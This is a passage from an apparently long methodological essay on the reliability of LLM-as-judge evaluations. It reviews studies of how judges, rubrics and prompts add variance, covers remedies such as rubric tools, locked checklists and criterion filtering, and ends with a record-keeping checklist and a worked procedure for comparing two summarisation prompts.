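Judges mattered far more in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), where three judges decided whether 141 responses from four chatbots were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety score. Differences between judges that depended on the item added 16.7%, and those that depended on the prompt's wording added 12.4%. The effect of wording that was common to all judges accounted for less than 0.5%.

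Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the average by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design but cut the error by only another 5%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Lin's, which describe the scores of single answers. In Messing's data, variation between runs has a large effect on a single safety verdict but almost disappears in an average over 141 responses. A user who rejects individual outputs would therefore gain more from repeat runs than the projections suggest. The judges' share, 73%, also rests on only three models, although it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them. The contrast with Lin's result still makes sense, because a judge has much more to decide when assessing a borderline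 refusal than when checking a response against an official answer.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had sixteen models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and analysed the squared difference between each rating and the pupils' learning gains. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in that error, and the choice of prompt for about 2%. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with experts' ratings, so much of the error was common to all of them. The small shares therefore do not mean that the models rated the lessons well.

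### Why more outputs cannot rescue a single judge

Many users care less about single outputs than about which prompt or model is better on average. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore applies the theory to systems, meaning a model together with its prompt. If $n_j$ judges each score every system's output once on $n_i$ test items, the error in the ranking of systems is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_i n_j}$$

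Here $\sigma^2_{si}$ is the system-by-item variance and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the system-by-judge variance. More items shrink every term except the one for system by judge. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the coefficient for rankings therefore approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

If a judge is biased toward the style of one rental prompt's summaries, it inflates their scores on every contract, so testing more contracts does not remove the bias.

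To measure the ceiling, Anand collected about 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, using nine judges, three runs and items from several benchmarks. Under a general rubric with a scale from 0 to 5, the ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.600. Anand included three of the nine judges only to study how the choice of judge affects the results: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. With only the other six judges, all current models, the ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.798, and the ceilings for the other three sets of items ranged from 0.829 to 0.929. The ceiling therefore depends on which other judges the user would accept as substitutes.

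It also depends on the rubric. In a separate comparison, Anand scored answers to MT-Bench questions under the general rubric and under the benchmark's own protocol, which has a different prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The figures below cover the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both versions.

| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own protocol |
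|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to the system | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Ceiling with one judge | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed to reach 0.80 with 30 items | 18 | 3 |

The experiment changed the prompt, the scale and the reference answers together, so it cannot show which of them raised the ceiling. Lin's results make the reference answers a likely cause, at least for questions with a right answer.

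The number of items an extra judge can replace depends on how close the target is to the ceiling for one judge, which is 0.798 under MT-Bench's own protocol. Reaching 0.75 takes either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77, so the second judge reduces the judgements per system only modestly, from 77 to 60. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

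Anand also calculates the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can reliably detect:

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

With the general rubric and one judge, this threshold for MT-Bench was 0.63 points on the 0-to-5 scale with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points. Some of them may still be real, because the threshold comes from 42 varied systems. A judge probably treats a model and its slightly improved successor more alike than two unrelated models, so the error in comparing them should be smaller.

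A confidence interval based on one judge makes this problem worse as the sample grows. In a simulation using judgements of 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt and checked how often they contained the average over all three judges and five prompts. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they had narrowed around one judge's answer and contained that average only 78% of the time.

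The low ceilings all come from scoring one output at a time. When Anand had four judges compare each system's answers with a baseline model's in pairs, in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That figure comes from only 11 systems, and some were much better than others, which makes ranking easier, but the ceiling was still above 0.95 without the oldest models. However, pairwise comparison introduced position bias, with the same system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

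Adding judges and items can raise the coefficient more than it raises agreement with human rankings. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the consensus of three experts, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving before the design reached its largest size.

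### How to measure the share due to human authors

Using a single rubric limits how stable a result can be, just as using a single judge does. No published study appears to have measured how much scores vary with the person who writes the rubric. In the closest evidence, Gerek and colleagues found that drawing new rubrics added about sixteen times as much variance as repeating the judging, but a model wrote those rubrics.

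A crossed design, in which every judge scores every output under every rubric, would fill the gap. Forty people could each write a rubric for summaries of rental contracts after reading the same ten examples, since the outputs people read can change their criteria. Three weeks later, each would write another rubric without seeing the first. Three judges from different companies would then score 60 summaries twice under all 80 rubrics. The summaries would come from six prompts applied to ten contracts, so the data would also show how much the ranking of prompts depends on who wrote the rubric.

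| Variance component | What it would measure | For one user | For all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author by output | Differences between authors that recur in both of their rubrics | Signal | Error |
| Rubric by output, within one author | Differences between two rubrics by the same person | Error | Error |
| Judge by output | Differences in how judges score particular summaries | Error | Error |
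| Remainder | Variation between runs and anything else | Error | Error |

Rubrics written three weeks apart by the same person could differ because the person worded the same wishes differently or because the wishes changed. Asking the person about each difference would help to distinguish the two causes.

The design also has to separate what authors want from how well they express it. Half the authors could write rubrics for themselves and half for the same client, using a page of notes that fully describes the client's needs. If the author-by-output variance were 0.30 among those writing for themselves and 0.10 among those writing for the client, about 0.20 would reflect differences in what people want. This estimate could be too high, because authors working from the same notes may copy their phrases, which would make their rubrics more alike.

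Each author who writes a rubric for their own use should also grade 20 of the summaries without a rubric. If scores from the manager's rubric match the manager's own grades no better than scores from the tenant's rubric do, the manager's rubric does not express what the manager wants, even if it separates the summaries consistently.

The study would need 28,800 judge calls. Gerek and colleagues typically paid about half a cent per judgement, so the calls would cost about $150, and the rubric authors' time would be the main expense. Recruiting only a few authors to save money would be a mistake, because the variance in strictness between them would be very uncertain. Kishore's simulation had only three models, and it estimated the variance in strictness between models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate from three or four rubric authors would be just as uncertain.

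The researchers would also have to make sure that the judge produces a new reply on each repeat run. Anand found that the service handling the judge calls initially returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

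## What makes these evaluations more reproducible, and at what cost?

Extra judges and runs reduce noise, but they don't change the rubric. Other remedies change the rubric or how the judge applies it. Some of these make scores more consistent by narrowing what the evaluation measures, so it may no longer measure what the user wanted to know.

### Help with writing the rubric

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that scores the user's rubric with another rubric. The user fills in a table of criteria, weights and three to six levels. GPT-4.1 then rates the draft rubric from 1 to 4 on how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the levels are, and how descriptive the language is. The user can click on a rating to see why it was not higher, ask for a rewritten rubric, and adopt it with one more click.

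In an experiment on iRULER, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third used iRULER, a third saw the same ratings without explanations, and a third saw only an overall score and a general comment. The finished rubrics averaged 86.3 out of 100 with iRULER, 79.7 with unexplained ratings and 78.4 with the general comment. The groups did not differ significantly in time taken or number of revisions.

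GPT-4.1 gave those scores using the same three criteria that the iRULER group was trying to meet, and participants could adopt rubrics that the model had written to meet them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving high scores to its own text. Scoring without the three criteria gave a similar gap (83.1, against 77.4 and 76.8), but those scores also came from a language model. Two English tutors checked the model's essay scores but not its rubric scores. Because each rubric was rated separately, the experiment also does not show whether two people with the same aim would write rubrics that lead to the same scores.

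A smaller study suggests a more direct benefit. Six people wrote rubrics, applied them to a text straight away, and revised them 1.9 times on average. One noticed that the judge was also correcting grammar under "organisation" and decided to limit that criterion to structure. Another found it overwhelming to think about the quality of the rubric and the text at the same time.

A rubric for grading rubrics cannot determine what "clear" should mean. The tenant's rubric and the property manager's could both earn top marks, since each can have distinct levels and descriptive wording. The ratings might even make the two rubrics more alike. If the model marks down the tenant's rubric for ignoring legal detail, the tenant may add a criterion for it even though he doesn't care about it.

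*MetricMate* starts from examples instead. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues first watched six people, most of them software professionals, write criteria for a chatbot that questions hospital patients. One participant could see that a reply containing "it sucks" was bad but struggled to turn that into a criterion. The researchers then designed a tool in which users drag outputs into groups and a model suggests what distinguishes the groups. A user can turn a suggestion into a criterion and divide it into narrower checks. For example, "friendliness" might become "uses a greeting" and "has a friendly tone".

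For each check, MetricMate shows sample outputs with the judge's verdicts. The user can reword the check or correct a verdict, and the corrected examples are added to the prompt the judge uses for the whole dataset. This should help people who recognise a good summary more easily than they can describe one, although examples help some judges and tasks more than others. The paper describes the design and the interviews behind it but does not test the finished tool.

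Participants in the interviews also disagreed about what they wanted from the chatbot, which no writing aid can fix. One wanted it to skip expressions of sympathy, while two others counted them in its favour. A better tool would help each of them write a more precise criterion, but their scores would then differ more consistently.

### Learning the rubric from past behaviour

A user who struggles to state criteria may already have followed them in earlier work. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PARL, which trains a model to write a personal rubric from up to ten of a user's past texts. A consistency check then removes any yes/no criterion that the past texts do not satisfy. At the strict setting, a criterion stays only if every text satisfies it.

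The training rewards criteria that distinguish the user's real text from imitations by language models. The table shows results for Amazon reviews, where a review passes only if it meets every criterion in that user's rubric. The generic reviews came from a model that was given no information about the user.

| How the model learned to write criteria | User's own reviews that pass | Reviews by the best imitator that pass | Generic reviews that pass |
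|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 93.1% | 93.0% | 54.8% |
| Reward for criteria that the user's text meets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward for also separating the user's text from imitations | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |

The criteria in the middle row fit each user's reviews perfectly, but they also fit everyone else's, so consistency alone proves little. For example, "Is written in complete sentences" would pass the check for most people without revealing anything about their taste.

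The check seems to help when training also rewards distinguishing the user's texts from imitations. Without the check, the lead over the best imitator fell from 2.6 to 1.1 percentage points, and the share of users who received a usable rubric fell from 99.3% to 90.5%. But PARL tests each criterion on the same texts it was drawn from. A stronger test would be to write one rubric from half of a user's history and another from the other half, then compare their scores on new outputs.

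Requiring every past text to satisfy a criterion also removes preferences that apply only sometimes. If one of the property manager's ten old summaries covered a contract without a deposit, the rubric would lose "states the deposit". If the manager began mentioning notice periods only last month, the rubric would lose that criterion too, because the older summaries don't meet it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats preferences as fixed.

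It also needs a reasonable amount of history. With two past reviews per user, the best imitator passed more often than the user did. With eight, the user passed more often, by 1.9 points. The tenant has probably never written a contract summary. His emails show how he writes, which may differ from what he wants to read. Past texts can also contain habits the author would not defend, such as forgetting to mention who pays for repairs.

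### Locking the rubric and adjusting the scores

A judge that reads a loosely worded rubric has to interpret it again for each output. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a method meant to prevent this. A model converts the rubric once into a checklist of 20 items, with rules about what evidence each item needs. The software then uses the same checklist for every output. It stores the checklist and rules with a hash, a short code computed from their text that changes if anyone edits them.

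For the manager's version of "clear", the items might include "states who pays for repairs". The judge marks each item 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. It must also quote supporting sentences, and the software checks that the quotations occur in the text. This catches invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the mark.

The last stage adjusts the scores to match human ones. It uses up to 200 outputs that people have already scored. A regression combines the judge's marks into a single number $z$, and the software converts this number to the human score at the same position in the distribution:

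$$\hat{y} = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{judge}}(z)\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{judge}}(z)$ is the share of the human-scored outputs whose number is at or below $z$, and $F_{\text{human}}^{-1}$ is the human score at that share. The software then rounds the result. If 20% of the trial summaries have numbers above 3.4, and the manager gave 20% of the trial summaries a 5, any later summary with a number above 3.4 gets a 5.

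This conversion keeps the summaries in the same order, although rounding can create ties. It can therefore correct a judge that is too strict for the manager's cut-off of 4, but it cannot improve the ranking for a tenant who reads only the top summary. The regression that precedes the conversion can change the ranking, because it can give some marks more weight than others.

Hong and colleagues tested the method with four judge models from 2024. The table shows how closely GPT-4o mini agreed with human scores (quadratic-weighted kappa) when each adjustment used 200 human-scored examples.

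| Texts | One direct score | Direct score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Adjusting the direct score produced between a third and just over half of the total gain. Locking does not account for all of the rest, because the regression in RULERS had several marks to weigh, while the adjusted direct score was a single number. When the judge interpreted the original rubric each time and the other stages stayed the same, agreement fell in all four comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.066, though none of the drops was much larger than its standard error.

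They also tested each rubric in reverse order and with different wording. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable under RULERS, but it tended to shift more under methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric. The difference was smaller for the structured-data task, whose rubric was already short and simple. This stability is encouraging, but it does not show that each text kept its score, because a judge could match the human scores equally well under two wordings while making its mistakes on different texts.

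Locking a converted checklist preserves one interpretation of the rubric, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is right or that a second conversion would produce the same one. When GPT-4o converted the rubric for summaries three times, it kept the same three broad qualities and wrote 20 items each time. But the checklists differed considerably in how many items called for a quotation from a single sentence (mean 11.7, standard deviation 7.2). In the coding study by Gerek and colleagues, rubrics of almost identical size and balance still ranked patches differently. The manager should therefore read the converted checklist before locking it.

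RULERS used about 4,800 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per argumentative essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct score. For most private users, providing the human scores would be a greater burden. Grading 200 summaries at one minute each takes over three hours, and users have to do it themselves because the judge is meant to follow their standard. With only 50 human-scored examples, the adjusted direct score did better on summaries than RULERS (0.362 against 0.281), so a user with few grades may be better off with the simpler method.

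### Removing criteria on which judges disagree

Another remedy is to keep only the criteria that judges apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, have at least three judges apply each criterion to a set of outputs and count the outputs on which all of them agree. They then estimate how consistently judges can apply the criterion:

$$\frac{1 + \text{outputs with full agreement}}{2 + \text{all outputs}}$$

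Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few outputs. At the strictest threshold the researchers tried, 0.80, a criterion with full agreement on nine of ten outputs scores $10/12 = 0.83$ and is kept, while one with full agreement on eight of ten scores $9/12 = 0.75$ and is dropped. With only two judges, the only available signal is whether they agree, and the researchers found no additional gain.

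On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The filter used no human labels, so the gain is evidence that some of the discarded criteria were hard to apply. But the judges did not become better at applying the remaining ones. Suppose a judge matches the manager on 95% of verdicts for six factual criteria and 60% for four criteria of taste, for an average of 81%. Deleting the four criteria of taste raises the average to 95% without changing any verdict.

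Agreement between judges was also a poor predictor of agreement with people. On JudgmentBench, which has human labels, the correlation between the estimate for each criterion and agreement with the labels was only 0.13. It was 0.59 and 0.56 on two sets of financial tasks where a language model supplied the reference labels. The judges on JudgmentBench also marked criteria as met more often than people did (56% to 63% of the time, against 47%), and filtering did not fully remove that difference.

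The filter discarded more than half of the criteria in both financial sets, leaving 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. A benchmark with hundreds of criteria may remain usable after such a loss, but a user with six criteria could lose the three that made the rubric personal.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, applies a wider set of filters. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 yes/no criteria, and three judges applied them to answers from 16 models. The researchers then removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, and those that the two best models failed while the worst passed. They also removed any criterion whose verdict changed when GPT-4.1 judged one model's answers three times at temperature zero. Together, these filters removed 34.9% of the criteria.

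| Scoring method | Ranks on which the least similar pair of judges agreed |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 |
| Separate criteria, unfiltered | 14 of 16 |
| Separate criteria, filtered | 16 of 16 |

Most of the improvement came before any filtering, when the judges switched from one overall score to separate criteria. The filters settled the remaining two ranks, but they used verdicts on the same 16 models, so new models would provide a better test. The share of unanimous verdicts on individual criteria fell from 87.6% to 83.8% because the filters removed the criteria that were easiest to agree on.

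Malaquias Junior and colleagues also report that filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, and conclude that the benchmark separates models better. The way percentage scores are calculated explains the increase. A criterion that every model passes doesn't affect the difference in the number of criteria two models pass, but it still counts in the total. Removing 4,512 such criteria would widen every gap by a factor of $12{,}920/8{,}408 = 1.54$, or 54%, which is slightly more than the observed increase, without adding any information.

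Validating the benchmark with all three judges cost about $213, and scoring another model with the cheapest judge costs about $2.10. For a private user, the bigger problem is that the filters may delete criteria the user needs. If the two most complete rental summaries contain legal Latin and the weakest does not, Prosa's rule would remove "contains no legal Latin" as misaligned with overall quality, although the tenant may care about it most. The filter for criteria that everything passes would remove "states the rent correctly" because it separates no models today, but the manager needs it to catch a future prompt that gets the rent wrong.

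Users can get most of the benefit without automatically deleting criteria. They should review any criterion on which judges disagree or whose verdicts change between runs, along with the disputed outputs. They can then rewrite the criterion, grade the outputs on it themselves, or keep it and report its scores separately. Han and Kim's experiment suggests that rewriting a criterion without human labels may only make the judges agree on the wrong reading.

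### What to record

Even with these remedies, another person can't repeat an evaluation if its details are missing. LLJ Cards, the 45-item questionnaire by Chehbouni and colleagues, suits a published study. Someone who wants to compare two prompts quickly is unlikely to complete it, but should still keep seven things.

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Full text, levels, weights and a version number | A later score may come from a changed definition |
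| Author | Who wrote it, for whom, and whether a model drafted any of it | Another author's rubric may reflect different wishes |
| Judge prompt | Everything the judge receives apart from the output, or the tool's version if the tool hides its part | Two tools can wrap the same criterion in different instructions |
| Judge | Exact model name, provider, date, temperature and reasoning setting | A new version can be stricter or more lenient |
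| Runs | Number of runs and every individual score | An average hides how much the scores varied |
| Combining rule | Formula, cut-off and treatment of missing or unreadable scores | The same scores can produce different winners |
| User's labels | The user's own grades, with dates, on outputs that played no part in writing the rubric | Nothing else in the record shows whether the scores match what the user wanted |

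The outputs also belong in this record, since nobody can rescore a summary that no longer exists. A hash of the rubric file, as in RULERS, is a simple way to show that the text has not changed since the evaluation. Studies of wording, rubrics and judge versions support recording all three. The choice of seven items is a judgement about how much recording an ordinary user will tolerate.

### A procedure for the tenant and the property manager

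Suppose the tenant and the manager want to compare two prompts for summarising rental contracts. Each of them works alone through the following steps.

1. **Read ten summaries and write a rubric.** The ten should come from both prompts, with the prompts' names hidden. Evidence from the EvalGen study supports reading outputs first, because its participants worked out their criteria while grading. The number ten and the hidden names are matters of judgement.
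2. **Grade 60 other summaries as pass or fail.** Both users grade the same 60 before seeing any of the judge's verdicts, then set 40 aside. Testing on examples that did not shape the rubric is standard practice. Grading before seeing the verdicts rests on the plausible assumption that people would otherwise drift towards them.
3. **Revise the rubric on the remaining 20.** The user compares the judge's verdicts with their own and rewrites any criterion that caused a mismatch. They also try a reworded version and a negated version of each criterion. Experiments on judge prompts support both checks. The user then freezes the rubric.
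4. **Run the judge on the 40 and compare.** Three runs are enough to reveal an erratic judge, though the right number depends on the judge and the task.
5. **Grade the 40 again after three weeks.** The summaries should appear in a new order and without the earlier grades. The Duke study supports a second grading, since researchers' scores for an unchanged idea varied considerably after about that long. No study has established the best delay.
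6. **Swap rubrics.** Each user grades 20 of the 40 as the other person's rubric requires, ignoring their own wishes. This step rests on reasoning alone.

The table shows invented results for the 40 summaries, assuming that each person and the judge pass about half of them. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would then match about 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|
| Tenant's first and second grades | 34 of 40 (85%) |
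| Manager's first and second grades | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Tenant and manager, first grades | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Tenant's first grades and the judge with his rubric | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Manager's first grades and the judge with the manager's rubric | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The two users agree with themselves far more than with each other, so most of their disagreement reflects a lasting difference in what they want. Changing the judge should not remove this difference, and reporting one averaged score for "clarity" would hide it.

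The tenant's rubric works well. The judge matches 83% of the grades he first gave. If he has a stable view of each summary, the formula for repeated choices between chatbot answers implies that a perfect judge would match about 92%. With 40 summaries, the 95% interval around 83% runs from about 68% to 91%, so the gap may be due to chance.

The manager grades consistently, but the judge matches those grades only slightly more often than chance. The swap helps find the cause. If the tenant, using the manager's rubric, matches the manager on 17 of 20 summaries, another person can understand the rubric as written, so the problem is more likely the judge, and the manager should try a different model. If the tenant matches on only 11, the rubric probably leaves out something the manager takes for granted, and the manager should rewrite it. After either change, the manager needs to grade some new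 summaries for the next test, because the original 40 have influenced the choice of model or rubric.

The tenant should also look for a pattern in his six changed grades. If five of them went from pass to fail on summaries that omit the notice period, he has probably adopted a new criterion. He should then add it to the rubric, give the rubric a new version number and rescore everything. If the changes go in both directions and have nothing in common, they are more likely noise, and rewriting the rubric to fit them would make it worse.

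Once both rubrics pass their tests, the same judge scores all the summaries from both prompts under each rubric, and the users report one result per rubric. One prompt may score higher under the tenant's rubric and the other under the manager's. A company that can use only one prompt then has to decide whose needs to prioritize, and making the judge more consistent does not settle that business decision.

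Each user grades 120 summaries, which takes about two hours at a minute each. A user with much less time should drop the swap first, then the second grading, but keep the grades on unseen summaries. Even 20 of those can show that a judge's grades don't reflect what the user meant, though 20 is too few to choose between two good judges.
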